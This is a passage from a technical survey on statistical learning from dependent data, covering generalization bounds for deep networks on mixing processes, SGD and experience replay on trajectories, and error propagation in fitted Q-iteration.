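The rate gets much worse as the dimension grows. With $d=20$, the error at a million samples is 0.1, and an error of 0.001 takes $10^{18}$ samples. But $d$ can sometimes be much smaller than the number of inputs. Suppose $f^*$ combines 16 inputs in pairs, combines the results in pairs, and so on, using functions of two variables with smoothness 2. The rate is then that of a two-dimensional problem, so the error at a million samples is 0.0001 instead of 0.063. Schmidt-Hieber proved this for independent data, and Alquier and Kengne (2024), in *Minimax optimality of deep neural networks on dependent data via PAC-Bayes bounds*, extend it to Markov chains.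 They note that classical methods such as wavelets cannot achieve this rate.

The dimension in the rate also drops if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. An image of a robot arm may have 7,056 pixels, but if four joint angles determine it and the image varies regularly enough with them, the images form a four-dimensional surface. Kohler and colleagues prove that the rate then depends on 4 rather than 7,056, including for exponentially $\beta$-mixing data.

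### Blocking multiplies the capacity term

Brown (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Data*, proves a bound of this form for trajectories. It concerns the squared distance between the fitted function and $f^*$, averaged over the steps of a fresh trajectory. For bounded data, block length $a$ and a large enough $u$, this error is at most a constant times

$$\frac an\big(D\log n+u\big)+\epsilon^2+\theta,$$

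except with probability $e^{-u}+4\log n\cdot\frac na\beta(a)$. Here $\epsilon$ is the largest error of the best network at any input, and $\theta$ is the amount by which the training loss exceeds its minimum, so the theorem also covers a network that has not quite reached the minimum. The input distribution may drift, and the noise needs mean zero only given the current input.

The block length multiplies the capacity because the proof limits the size of the functions but not how narrow their peaks can be, as in the section on wrong models.

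For exponentially mixing data, Brown and Kohler and colleagues use blocks of about $(\ln n)^2$ steps, which in effect replaces $n$ with $n/(\ln n)^2$. At a million samples, $(\ln n)^2$ is 191, so the effective sample size is about 5,200. In the example with $s=2$ and $d=4$, the error rises from $0.001$ to $5{,}200^{-1/2}\approx0.014$. The best network also becomes much smaller, with $M^2$ falling from 1,000 for independent data to 72. Keeping $M^2=1{,}000$ would give a bound of 0.19.

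The block length of 191 does not depend on the mixing time. Blocks of length $(\log n)^2$ are eventually long enough for any exponential rate, so the user does not need to know the rate. But if $\beta(k)$ falls like $e^{-ck}$, the failure probability starts to vanish only when $\log n$ exceeds $1/c$. For the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05, this happens at about 13,000 steps. For a chain that switches ten times less often, it happens at about $10^{43}$ steps. At a million steps, the slower chain needs blocks of about 860 steps, and the error is 0.029.

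The loss is larger when $\beta(k)$ decays more slowly than exponentially. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $e^{-c\sqrt k}$, Kohler and colleagues use blocks of $(\log n)^4$ steps, so a million steps give 27 blocks and an error of 0.19. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-2}$, Brown's rate is $n^{-1/3}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms.

The complete theorems contain more logarithms than these calculations. For least squares with bounded inputs and targets with normal-like tails, Brown obtains

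$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n)^8 .$$

Two of the eight powers of $\log n$ come from the block length, three from the pseudo-dimension of a deep and wide network, one from the factor $\log n$ next to $D$, and two from cutting off large targets at about $\log n$. At a million samples the expression is 1.3 million, and the best network size in the same theorem only reduces it to 36. Allowing unbounded inputs, as in an autoregressive process, adds another $(\log n)^8$ in this example. The theorem shows how fast the error falls as data accumulate, but it gives no useful error bound for a data set of realistic size.

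### Using the spectral gap instead of blocks

Alquier and Kengne avoid blocks by using a version of Bernstein's inequality for stationary Markov chains. It measures dependence by the pseudo-spectral gap $\gamma$, which also works for chains that are not reversible. Let $P$ be the operator that turns a function of the state into its expected value one step later, and $P^*$ the same operator for the chain run backwards in time. The eigenvalues of $(P^*)^kP^k$ are all real, and the largest is 1. Let $g_k$ be the gap between 1 and the next largest eigenvalue. Then $\gamma$ is the largest value of $g_k/k$ over all $k \ge 1$. If the mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is finite, $\gamma$ is at least $1/(2t_{\text{mix}})$.

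Their theorem replaces $n$ with $n\gamma$. In their example, inputs come from two sources, each uniform on its own half of the input space. The source switches with probability $p\le1/2$ at every step, which gives $\gamma=4p(1-p)$. For $p=0.05$, the sources follow the two-state chain, and $\gamma=0.19$. A million steps then count as 190,000, and the error is 0.0023 instead of the 0.014 from blocking. The network adds a further factor of $(\log n\gamma)^3$, about 1,800 here, which is also present for independent data.

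The theorem does not concern the empirical risk minimizer. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which means that it covers a predictor drawn at random from a distribution fitted to the data. Alquier and Kengne start from a prior that favours networks with few nonzero weights. They multiply the prior density at each network by $e^{-\lambda\hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is the training loss, and draw a network from the result. The theorem prescribes

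$$\lambda=\frac{n\gamma}{32K+10},$$

where $K$ bounds the ratio of the mean squared excess loss to the excess risk. For targets and functions of size at most 1, $K=16$ is enough, so $\lambda$ is about 1,900 for a million independent samples and 360 for the two-source chain. With dependent data the training loss therefore counts for less against the prior.

Setting $\lambda$ requires knowing a lower bound on $\gamma$. One can estimate $\gamma$ from the path if the state space is finite, but Alquier and Kengne doubt that this is possible in general if it is infinite. Sampling from such a distribution over networks is also hard.

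They call the method minimax optimal, which means no method has a faster rate in the worst case, up to logarithms. The lower bounds behind this claim describe how the error depends on $n$ when $\gamma$ is fixed, so they do not show that the factor $\gamma$ is necessary.

### How much of the loss comes from the data

Dependence in the two-source chain barely increases the error from noise in a method simpler than a network, which divides the input space into 1,000 equal cells and predicts the average target in each. With a million independent inputs and independent noise of variance 1, noise contributes 0.001 to the squared error. The two-source chain differs only in that the share of time spent in each source varies more, which raises the noise contribution by about 0.002%.

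A harder case is the chain from earlier sections that repeats its input with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a new one. A million steps contain only about 50,000 distinct inputs. If the noise is still drawn anew at every step and the best prediction by cells has squared error 0.001, dependence raises the total error from 0.0020 to 0.0021.

The formula for the long-run variance explains this. The residual of the best predictor in the class is the noise plus the approximation error. Only the approximation error is correlated along the path, and its mean square is 0.001. Its long-run variance is about 39 times that, or 0.04, compared with 1 for the noise. A larger class has a smaller approximation error, so this effect of dependence vanishes as the data and the class grow.

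In both examples, the factors 191 and $1/\gamma$ therefore come from the proofs. The loss is real in two cases from earlier sections: when the noise itself persists, and when the noise is small and the class contains functions that differ from $f^*$ only in tiny regions.

### Which networks meet the conditions for a rate without deflation

The theorem by Ziemann and colleagues has no block length in its leading term, but its weakly sub-Gaussian condition, $\|h\|_\infty\le L\|h\|^\eta$, limits narrow peaks in $h$. Here $L$ is a constant, not the network's depth.

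ReLU networks with unrestricted weights, as in Brown's theorem, violate this condition. Three hidden units can produce a triangular bump of height 1 and half-width $w$. For inputs spread evenly over $[0,1]$, the bump's root mean square is $\sqrt{2w/3}$, which is 0.0008 for $w=10^{-6}$ and approaches 0 as $w$ shrinks. The height stays at 1, so no single choice of $L$ and $\eta$ satisfies the condition for all such bumps.

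Bounding the weights limits how fast the network's output can change. The argument in the section on correct models then gives $\eta=2/(d+2)$ for inputs that fill a $d$-dimensional region fairly evenly, so the burn-in grows as the block length to the power $d+2$. For $d=4$ and blocks of 100 steps, this factor alone is $10^{12}$.

Networks with finite-precision weights form a finite class, and every finite class meets the condition with $\eta=1$. But for networks with a million 32-bit weights, $\log N$ is about 22 million, and the constant $L$ must be large enough to hold for the narrowest bump that these networks can represent.

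The theorem also requires a convex class or a correct model. Networks that grow with the data to approximate $f^*$ usually meet neither condition, since their class is usually not convex and they always miss $f^*$ by a little. Among neural networks, this leaves those of fixed size with bounded weights, when the true function is itself such a network.

The class of all functions with bounded derivatives up to order $s$ is convex and does limit peaks, but its burn-in contains a sum over finer and finer covers that is finite only if $s$ exceeds about $1.37\,d$. With four inputs this requires six derivatives, so the theorem does not cover the example with $s=2$.

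### Networks larger than their data

In the running example, the best capacity for a million samples is about 1,000, but practitioners often train networks with more weights than samples. Brown's theorem requires $n\ge4D$, so it does not cover such networks if they can fit arbitrary targets at all the recorded inputs.

Alquier and Kengne's theorem partly removes the dependence on size. Its capacity term multiplies the number of nonzero weights by the depth and the logarithm of the total number of weights. With the other factors fixed, increasing the total from a million to a billion therefore raises this term by only half. But the user has to draw a sparse network from the prescribed distribution instead of training a dense one.

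Another approach, used by Truong (2022) in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* for classifiers trained on a Markov chain, bounds the size of the weights instead of their number. The bound on the error rate is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong, or gets right by only a small margin, plus a capacity term and terms that shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. The capacity term contains a product over the layers. If each layer has an activation function with slope at most 1 and the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most 10, each layer contributes a factor of 21, so the product for five layers is about four million.

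The capacity term also lacks a factor for dependence. Like Do and colleagues, Truong attaches independent random signs to the steps of the path, and the only correction is a term that does not grow with the class. In the counterexample of the previous section, this correction is 0.002 and the lemma bounds the expected largest gap by 0.047, but the gap is about 0.14. A more persistent chain also contradicts Truong's theorem for general classes. In this example, the repeat probability is 0.999, the path has a billion steps, the labels are all the same, and the class contains $e^{5{,}000}$ classifiers that label each tiny cell at random. The best classifier has a training error of about 0.43, so the theorem guarantees a true error of at most about 0.46, but every classifier in the class has a true error of 0.50.

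Kohler and colleagues analyse a very large network trained by gradient descent. It consists of many small networks side by side, whose outputs it adds up with adjustable weights. The inner weights start at random values and the output weights at zero. For exponentially mixing data the expected squared error is at most

$$c(\varepsilon)\,n^{-2s/(2s+d)+\varepsilon}$$

for every $\varepsilon>0$. The term $\varepsilon$ can hide large factors. At a million samples, the factor of 14 from blocking equals $n^{0.19}$, while the main exponent is only 0.5.

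Gradient descent barely changes the inner weights in this analysis. Some of the small networks start close to a good approximation by chance, and training finds suitable output weights for them. The full network must be enormous for enough small networks to start this way. For $s=2$ and $d=4$, each small network has four layers of 144 units and about 63,000 inner weights, and the theorem requires the number of small networks to grow faster than $n^{190{,}000}$. This growth is polynomial in $n$, as the paper says, but the resulting network would be too large to build.

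The scale of the initial weights, not their number, limits the network's capacity. The first-layer weights are of order $n^{1/(2s+d)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so the fitted function cannot have features much narrower than $n^{-1/(2s+d)}$. Describing such a function in $d$ dimensions takes about $n^{d/(2s+d)}$ numbers, which is again 1,000 in the example.

The theorems compare as follows, for inputs in a bounded region:

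| Theorem | Dependence | Network | Bound, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | $\beta(k)\le e^{-ck}$, drift allowed | ReLU, any weights, near-minimal training loss | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n)^8$ |
| Brown | $\beta(k)\le k^{-c}$, drift allowed | Same | Nearly $\big(n^{c/(1+c)}\big)^{-2s/(2s+d)}$ |
| Alquier and Kengne | Stationary Markov chain with gap $\gamma$ | Sparse, bounded weights, drawn at random | $(n\gamma)^{-2s/(2s+d)}(\log n\gamma)^3$ |
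| Kohler and colleagues | $\beta(k)\le Ce^{-ck}$, no drift | Extremely wide, gradient descent | $n^{-2s/(2s+d)+\varepsilon}$ |
| Truong | Markov chain | Bounded weight norms, classification | Training margin error plus order $1/\sqrt n$; proof has a gap |

Networks used in practice are far larger than those in Brown's theorem and far smaller than those in the theorem by Kohler and colleagues. Their inner weights also change during training, which may be how they learn structure such as the pairs in the 16-input example. According to Kohler and colleagues, it is unknown even for independent data whether gradient descent can exploit such a composition unless the network or the number of training steps grows exponentially with the sample size. None of these theorems explains why a network with more weights than samples, trained until it fits a noisy trajectory almost exactly, should predict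 the next trajectory well.

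## Training order, stochastic gradient descent and experience replay

The bounds so far mostly concern the empirical risk minimizer, which depends on the training data but not on their order. A learning agent rarely computes this minimizer. Instead, it takes a gradient step on each sample or small batch as the data arrive, so the order of the samples in a trajectory affects the result.

For linear predictions $\langle w,x\rangle$, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with step size $\alpha$ makes the update

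$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha X_t\big(\langle w_t,X_t\rangle-Y_t\big).$$

The error of SGD has two parts. The starting error comes from the initial weights and shrinks during training, and the noise error comes from the randomness of the targets. Tail averaging, which returns the average of the weights over the second half of the run, reduces the noise error. For independent data, SGD with a constant step size and tail averaging achieves the best possible rate for both parts.

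### A constant step size on a trajectory

Take the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05. Let the input be 1 in one state and 0.5 in the other, and let the target always be 1. No single $w$ predicts 1 in both states, and the best compromise is $w=1.2$. If the inputs were independent, the mean of the SGD weights would converge to 1.2. On the trajectory it converges to

$$\frac{6+27\alpha}{5+18\alpha},$$

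which is 1.279 for $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.210 for $\alpha=0.01$.

Least squares gives the input 1 four times as much influence as the input 0.5, because its gradients are larger. SGD gives the two states more equal influence, because the chain stays in a state for 20 steps on average. During a visit to the input 1, SGD moves $w$ close to 1, the best value for that state alone, and the remaining steps change it little. If the visits were extremely long, $w$ would spend half its time at 1 and half at 2, with an average of 1.5.

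More data do not remove this bias. Tail averaging doesn't either, because the weights it averages all have the same wrong mean. Bresler and colleagues prove that there is a quickly mixing chain on which, for any constant step size $\alpha$, the mean weights stay at least a constant times $\alpha$ away from the best weights. A smaller step reduces the bias but makes the starting error decay more slowly.

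This bias arises only when the residual depends on the state. Even with independent noise, SGD's excess risk can exceed that of least squares by a factor of the mixing time. In a simplified example, the input cycles through ten unit vectors and stays at each for 100 steps. Each vector has its own weight, which SGD updates only during visits to that vector. With $\alpha=0.5$, the weight at the end of a visit depends almost entirely on the last few noise terms, and it stays fixed for the next 900 steps. Tail averaging over 100,000 steps therefore averages only about 50 noisy values per weight. The excess risk is $0.0054\,\sigma^2$, against $0.0001\,\sigma^2$ for least squares on the same data.

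The lower bound of Bresler and colleagues for such a chain is, up to a constant, $\alpha\,t_{\text{mix}}\,\sigma^2d/n$. Their summary omits $\alpha$, an important factor. In the example, $\alpha=0.01$ reduces the excess risk to $0.0002\,\sigma^2$, as good as least squares on the half of the data that enters the average. However, the starting error then shrinks only by a factor of $e$ per 1,000 steps, whereas with $\alpha=0.5$ it is gone after the first visit.

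### Dropping samples and running interleaved copies

A simple remedy is to keep only one sample in every $K$. Bresler and colleagues set $K$ to about $5\,t_{\text{mix}}\log_2 n$, which makes the kept samples so close to independent that the remaining dependence adds only a term of order $1/n^2$ to the error. When the model is wrong, the resulting error matches their worst-case lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

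This can be very wasteful on a particular chain. The two-state chain has a mixing time of 7, so with a million steps the rule gives $K=700$ and keeps about 1,430 samples. The full path estimates the mean state as precisely as 52,600 independent samples would.

If the noise is independent, the discarded samples are useful. Bresler and colleagues run $K$ copies of SGD, where copy $i$ trains on steps $i,K+i,2K+i,\dots$. Each copy's inputs are nearly independent. The average of all copies uses every noise term, so its noise error is of order $\sigma^2d/n$, with no mixing-time factor. The starting error still decays $K$ times more slowly than with independent data, because each copy takes only $n/K$ steps. Abélès and colleagues use the same interleaving in their proof for the delayed game.

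Both methods require a value for the mixing time.

### Replay from separated buffers

Experience replay stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on samples drawn from it. Bresler and colleagues analysed a version of it for inputs that drift slowly through a high-dimensional space,

$$X_{t+1}=\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}\,X_t+\epsilon\,G_{t+1},$$

where $G_{t+1}$ is normal with covariance $I/d$, so that inputs have length about 1. The mixing time is of order $\log(d)/\epsilon^2$. Targets are linear in the input with independent noise.

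Plain SGD is slow here because successive inputs are nearly parallel. A full step on $X_t$ removes the error of the weights along $X_t$. The next input points in almost the same direction, so only its new part, of size $\epsilon$, gives further information. On average, a step on an independent input would remove a fraction $1/d$ of the squared error, but a step on the next input on the path removes only $\epsilon^2/d$.

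The replay algorithm works as follows:

1. Cut the path into buffers of $u+B$ steps and discard the first $u$ steps of each, so that the buffers are nearly independent.
2. Take $B$ gradient steps, each on a sample drawn uniformly from the $B$ steps left in the buffer.
3. Move on to the next buffer, starting from the current weights.
4. Return the average of the weights reached at the end of each buffer in the second half of the path.

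Two samples drawn at random from a long buffer usually lie far apart in time and point in different directions, so each step corrects a new part of the error. The gain depends on how many eigenvalues of $\frac1B\sum_jX_jX_j^\top$ are at least $1/B$, because $B$ random steps roughly halve the error in the corresponding directions. A pattern that oscillates at $\theta$ radians per step along the path has an eigenvalue of about $\frac1B\cdot\frac{\epsilon^2}{\epsilon^4/4+\theta^2}$. This is at least $1/B$ when $\theta$ is below about $\epsilon$, which holds for a share $\epsilon/\pi$ of all patterns. A buffer therefore has on the order of $\epsilon B$ such directions, and the starting error shrinks by a constant factor every $d/\epsilon$ steps instead of every $d/\epsilon^2$.

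If the mixing time is 100 and we ignore its $\log d$ factor, $\epsilon$ is 0.1. Up to constants, plain SGD then needs $100d$ steps to shrink the starting error by a factor of $e$, SGD with replay needs $10d$, and SGD on independent inputs needs $d$. The bound on the noise error of replay is of order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}\,\sigma^2d/n$, which is also ten times the value for independent data.

The theorem's conditions are far from practice, since it requires $B\ge1/\epsilon^7$, which is ten million steps at $\epsilon=0.1$, and a dimension of order $B^4$, or $10^{28}$. Bresler and colleagues therefore ran a simulation with $d=10$, $\epsilon=0.01$, noise of standard deviation 0.001 and buffers of only $1/\epsilon^2=10{,}000$ steps, averaged over 100 runs. The error began to fall after about $d\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}}$ samples with replay, and after about $d\,t_{\text{mix}}$ with plain SGD or sample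 dropping. By 50,000 samples, the error that replay retained from its starting point was smaller than its error from noise.

The final squared error of the weights matched the predicted $2\sigma^2d^2/(\epsilon n)$. Exact least squares on the same path would have an error of about $\sigma^2d^2/n$, 200 times smaller. Replay thus recovered much of the speed that plain SGD loses, but the constant step size still left most of the path's information about $w$ unused.

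### What a buffer does to dependence

In the usual form of replay, the buffer always holds the latest $N$ transitions, and each training step uses a random batch from it. Di Castro Shashua, Mannor and Di Castro (2022), in *Analysis of Stochastic Processes through Replay Buffers*, computed how this changes the covariance. If a stationary quantity has covariance $C(k)$ at lag $k$, the averages over two batches drawn $k$ steps apart have covariance

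$$C_{\text{batch}}(k)=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{j=-N+1}^{N-1}(N-|j|)\,C(k+j),$$

whatever the batch size. They conclude that the buffer reduces covariance by a factor of $N$. For the two-state chain and a buffer of 10,000 steps, the formula gives:

| Lag | Covariance on the trajectory | Covariance between batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0019 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0019 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0017 |
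| 5,000 | 0 | 0.00095 |

Batches a few steps apart are almost uncorrelated, but from about lag 60 they are more correlated than the original samples, and their covariance reaches zero only at lag 10,000. The buffer spreads the dependence over more lags without removing it. The weights $(N-|j|)/N^2$ add up to 1, so the covariances over all lags have the same sum before and after replay, which is 19 in this example.

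Experience replay still helps when an estimate depends mostly on recent updates. Suppose we estimate the mean state of the chain by moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. The estimate then depends mostly on the last ten or so steps, which is less time than the chain typically spends in a state on one visit, and its variance is 0.50. If each update instead uses the mean of a batch of 32 drawn from a buffer of 10,000 steps, the variance is 0.0035. Of this, 0.0019 comes from the steps in the buffer and 0.0016 from the random choice of batches. The plain average of a million steps has a variance of 0.00002.

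In *Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay*, Lim and Lee (2023) found the same two sources of error in temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. They studied TD learning with one table entry per state, data from the policy being evaluated and a constant step size. Their bound on the squared error contains terms of order $\sqrt{t_{\text{mix}}/N}$ for a buffer of size $N$ and $1/\sqrt L$ for a batch of size $L$, and longer training removes neither.

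The constants are very large. With ten equally likely states, two actions, rewards up to 1, $\gamma=0.9$, a mixing time of 10 and a buffer of a million transitions, the buffer term alone is about 13 million, although the squared error cannot exceed 4,000. The two terms also do not shrink with the step size, unlike the bounds for TD without replay that Lim and Lee use for comparison. In the mean-state example, a small enough step makes the estimate average over more than one buffer, and its error keeps falling. The bound therefore shows how the guarantee depends on buffer and batch size, but it cannot be used to decide whether to add a buffer.

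### Replay cannot add information

Replay reorders recorded data and cannot add information that the trajectory lacks. In the example with inputs 1 and 0.5, if SGD samples uniformly from a fixed buffer of 10,000 steps, the mean of its weights converges to the least-squares solution for that buffer. This removes the bias of 0.079 that SGD with $\alpha=0.1$ has on the trajectory. But the buffer's solution still differs from 1.2 by about 0.014, because the share of time in each state varies from path to path. For 10,000 independent samples, the typical difference would be 0.003. If the path never left one room of a two-room environment, every batch will contain data from that room only.

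The error bound of a recent method has the same limit. *Multiscale replay* (Nakul, Li and Pananjady, 2026) goes through a buffer of $B$ steps in epochs. Epoch $k$ restarts from fresh weights and takes $2^k$ gradient steps, on samples $B/2^k$ steps apart. Early epochs use a few distant samples, and the last one uses every sample in order. The method does not require knowing the mixing time, but its guarantee requires a buffer much longer than the mixing time.

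With $\tau$ for a version of the mixing time, the noise error after an epoch of $m$ steps is, up to constants and logarithms, proportional to

$$\frac1m\Big(\frac{\tau m}{B}+1\Big)=\frac\tau B+\frac1m .$$

For $B=131{,}072$ and $\tau=100$, an epoch of 1,024 steps gives an error of 0.0017 and the final epoch gives 0.0008. However many steps the method takes, the error cannot fall below $\tau/B$, which is the value for about 1,300 independent samples. The method saves computation because a few thousand gradient steps come close to the error that a serial pass reaches after 131,072.

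Nakul and colleagues also prove that runs with widely spaced samples end up about as far from the solution as runs on independent data. The theorem requires a step size of at most one over the number of steps, up to a constant. In linear problems such as TD learning, steps this small leave at least about 37% of the starting error, so the theorem compares two runs that are far from converged.

Their experiments are more informative. They evaluated a policy on a chain with 30 states, 16 features and $\gamma=0.8$, using a buffer of 150,000 samples and averaging over 50 instances. Plain TD learning used the samples in order, and sample dropping used every fifth one. When the chain stayed in its state with probability 0.89, sample dropping matched training on independent data for 30,000 steps and then ran out of samples. Plain TD reached a similar error more slowly, and multiscale replay reached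 the lowest error of the three. When the probability was 0.95, a gap of five steps was too short and sample dropping did much worse, while multiscale replay's error hardly changed.

### Old data from old policies

So far the process that fills the buffer has stayed the same. But when an agent changes its policy while learning, a larger buffer also contains data from older policies. Choosing the buffer size is then like choosing the window in the earlier example of an agent that gradually switches from one action to another, where the latest 1,260 of 10,000 steps gave the smallest error bound.

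*On the Convergence of Experience Replay in Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Xie and Feng, 2021) proves this trade-off for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. These methods can weight each old sample by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The weight corrects for the choice of action, but the recorded states still come from the old policy, which causes bias. The bias grows with how far the policy has moved, the age of the data and the mixing time. It vanishes in the long run if the steps shrink and the buffer grows slowly enough. According to *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026), a buffer of constant size meets the condition on buffer growth.

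Old data do less harm in Q-learning because the mean of the target, given a state and action, does not depend on which policy chose the action. An old transition is therefore still a correct example. Old data change only how often each state-action pair appears in the buffer, which matters if the network cannot represent $TQ$ or if the current policy visits states that are rare in the buffer.

### Deep value networks without a replay buffer

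Running many copies of an environment in parallel is another way to get less correlated batches. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to train a deep Q-network, in a method called PQN. PQN collects a short stretch of data from every copy under the current exploration policy, trains on it and discards it. It also drops the target network, the delayed copy of the network that DQN uses to compute its targets. For stability, it normalizes the activations in each layer and uses targets that combine rewards over several steps.

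On ten Atari games, PQN scored higher than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. It also beat two improved versions of DQN with the same number of frames, using 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million. To match the median score of Rainbow, a more elaborate extension of DQN, it needed 100 million extra frames but only about a fiftieth of the time. It reached human level in 40 of 57 games and fell short mainly in games where exploration is hard. After a billion steps of the survival game Craftax, PQN with a recurrent network scored 16% and PPO 15.3%.

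These comparisons change several things at once, so they do not isolate the effect of the buffer. In an ablation that does, Gallici and colleagues gave PQN a buffer of a million transitions. This version reached the same final performance but took about six times as long to train, probably because random access to some 30 gigabytes of memory is slow. In this setting, fresh data from parallel copies of the environment were therefore as good as replayed data.

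Parallel copies give independent samples at each time step, but successive samples from one copy are as dependent as before. Splitting 10,000 steps of the two-state chain among 100 copies therefore barely helps, as with the episodes in the section on changing distributions. For estimating the mean state, the 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 580 independent samples when split this way, compared with 526 when they come from a single path. The main statistical advantage of parallel copies is that they can start in different places and so reach regions that a single path, and any replay of it, would miss.

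It is less clear how many copies of the environment are useful. Gallici and colleagues found that PQN clearly benefits from more copies. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) found that more copies did not significantly improve PQN's performance and only mildly improved measures of its learning dynamics, although they did improve PPO on simulated robot tasks.

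A robot in the real world has only one copy of its environment. Streaming methods can work with a single copy. They learn from each transition once and discard it before the next arrives, so the network sees the trajectory in its original order. Until recently, this was usually unstable with deep networks. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) describes what made it work: normalized observations, rewards and activations; eligibility traces, which pass each new error back to earlier predictions; and an optimizer that limits the step size to avoid overshooting. The linear theory also gives a reason to take smaller steps, because the loss from dependence grew with $\alpha$ in the example with ten unit vectors.

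*Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead chooses each step size so that the network's output changes by an intended amount. In value prediction, continuous control and tasks with discrete actions, the resulting methods often performed about as well as baselines that use batches and replay buffers.

Researchers have also used streaming to train physical robots from scratch, for example an arm to reach for a target and a Roomba to navigate. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) reports that four-legged walking and object manipulation remain harder and less efficient to learn this way. It therefore pretrains the policy in parallel simulations and uses streaming only to adapt it.

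## Fitted Q-iteration with deep networks

Fitted Q-iteration repeats the regression from the first section to find a policy that earns high rewards. It starts from a function $Q_0$ and runs for $K$ rounds. In each round $k$, it fits $Q_k$ to targets computed from $Q_{k-1}$. The final policy $\pi_K$ takes the action with the highest $Q_K$ value in each state. DQN works in roughly the same way. Its target network holds $Q_{k-1}$ fixed, and each round consists of the gradient steps between two updates of that network.

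### From regression error to policy error

The standard guarantee bounds the gap between $Q^*$ and $Q^{\pi_K}$, the value function of the final policy. The proof has four steps:

1. Each round is a regression problem with the true function $TQ_{k-1}$.
2. If $Q_{k-1}$ is fixed, the noise has mean zero given the past, so regression theory bounds the error of the round.
3. The errors of the rounds accumulate, at a cost of two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$.
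4. A concentrability coefficient converts the error under the training distribution $\sigma$ into an error under the states and actions that other policies visit.

Because the true function changes from round to round, the network class has to approximate $TQ$ for every $Q$ it contains. Bellman completeness is the assumption that it can do so exactly. Enlarging the class doesn't always help, since every added function $Q$ brings a new target $TQ$. Fan and colleagues show when smooth targets make the assumption plausible. If the next state has a density $p(s'\mid s,a)$, then

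$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\int\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,ds'.$$

In $TQ$, the state $s$ appears only in $r$ and $p$, so $TQ$ is smooth in $s$ if both are, even if the network $Q$ is not. With deterministic transitions, there is no averaging over next states, so kinks in $Q$ carry over to the next target.

To see where the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ come from, suppose that $Q_k$ differs from $TQ_{k-1}$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action. Since $T$ shrinks the largest distance to $Q^*$ by a factor $\gamma$,

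$$\|Q_k-Q^*\|_\infty\le\varepsilon+\gamma\,\|Q_{k-1}-Q^*\|_\infty .$$

After many rounds the distance is therefore at most about $e=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Because the policy acts on these estimates, in each state it may choose an action that is worse by up to $2e$, and the discounted sum of these losses is up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

Least squares doesn't control the error at every state, only its mean square under $\sigma$. Suppose the agent starts from a distribution $\mu$ and follows any sequence of policies for $m$ steps. Let $\nu$ be the resulting distribution of state-action pairs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean error under $\nu$ is at most the root-mean-square error under $\sigma$ times

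$$\Big(\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\Big(\frac{d\nu}{d\sigma}\Big)^2\Big]\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Let $\kappa(m)$ be the largest value of this factor over all sequences of policies. The coefficient $\phi$ is a weighted average of the $\kappa(m)$, with weights $(1-\gamma)^2m\gamma^{m-1}$. For $\gamma=0.99$ the average lag $m$ under these weights is 199 steps, so $\phi$ depends on which states policies could reach hundreds of steps later.

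In the two-room example, 5% of the data come from the far room. If some policy can stay there, and state-action pairs within each room occur in the same proportions as in the data, $\kappa(m)$ is at most $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. If a policy can settle on a single pair that makes up one millionth of the data, the factor is 1,000.

Together these steps give the bound that Fan and colleagues use,

$$\|Q^*-Q^{\pi_K}\|_{1,\mu}\le\frac{2\gamma\,\phi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_k\|Q_k-TQ_{k-1}\|_\sigma+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R_{\max},$$

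where the left side is the mean absolute difference under $\mu$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the last term falls below 1 after about 1,050 rounds. The regression error enters with a factor of $19{,}800\,\phi$. Even with perfect coverage, $\phi=1$, an error of 0.001 per round allows a policy error of about 20 on a scale where values reach 100.

### Why one path cannot simply serve every round

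In the first round, $Q_0$ doesn't depend on the data, so the noise is a martingale difference sequence, as in the section on correct models. The second round uses the same path with $Q_1$ in the targets. Because $Q_1$ was fitted to that path, the recorded next state $S_{i+1}$ influenced $Q_1$ and is no longer a fresh draw at which to evaluate it.

As an extreme case, suppose that each state is drawn independently from a continuous distribution, that there are two actions, and that every reward is $+1$ or $-1$ by a fair coin flip. Every true value is 0. Suppose also that the function class is rich enough to memorize the data, so that starting from $Q_0=0$, the first fit equals the recorded reward at each recorded pair and 0 everywhere else. In the second round, the target for step $i$ contains $\max_aQ_1(S_{i+1},a)$. This maximum is 1 if the next recorded reward was $+1$ and 0 otherwise, because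 the action not taken has estimate 0. Its average is $1/2$, whereas a fresh next state would almost surely differ from every recorded state and give 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the noise now has mean 0.495 instead of 0. Further rounds on the same path push the estimates at recorded pairs up to about 5 on average.

Using fresh data in each round avoids the problem. One can cut a single trajectory into $K$ consecutive stretches and use them in order, one per round. $Q_{k-1}$ then depends only on earlier data, so the noise still has mean zero, even without gaps between stretches. But with 1,050 rounds, a trajectory of a million steps provides only about 950 steps per round.

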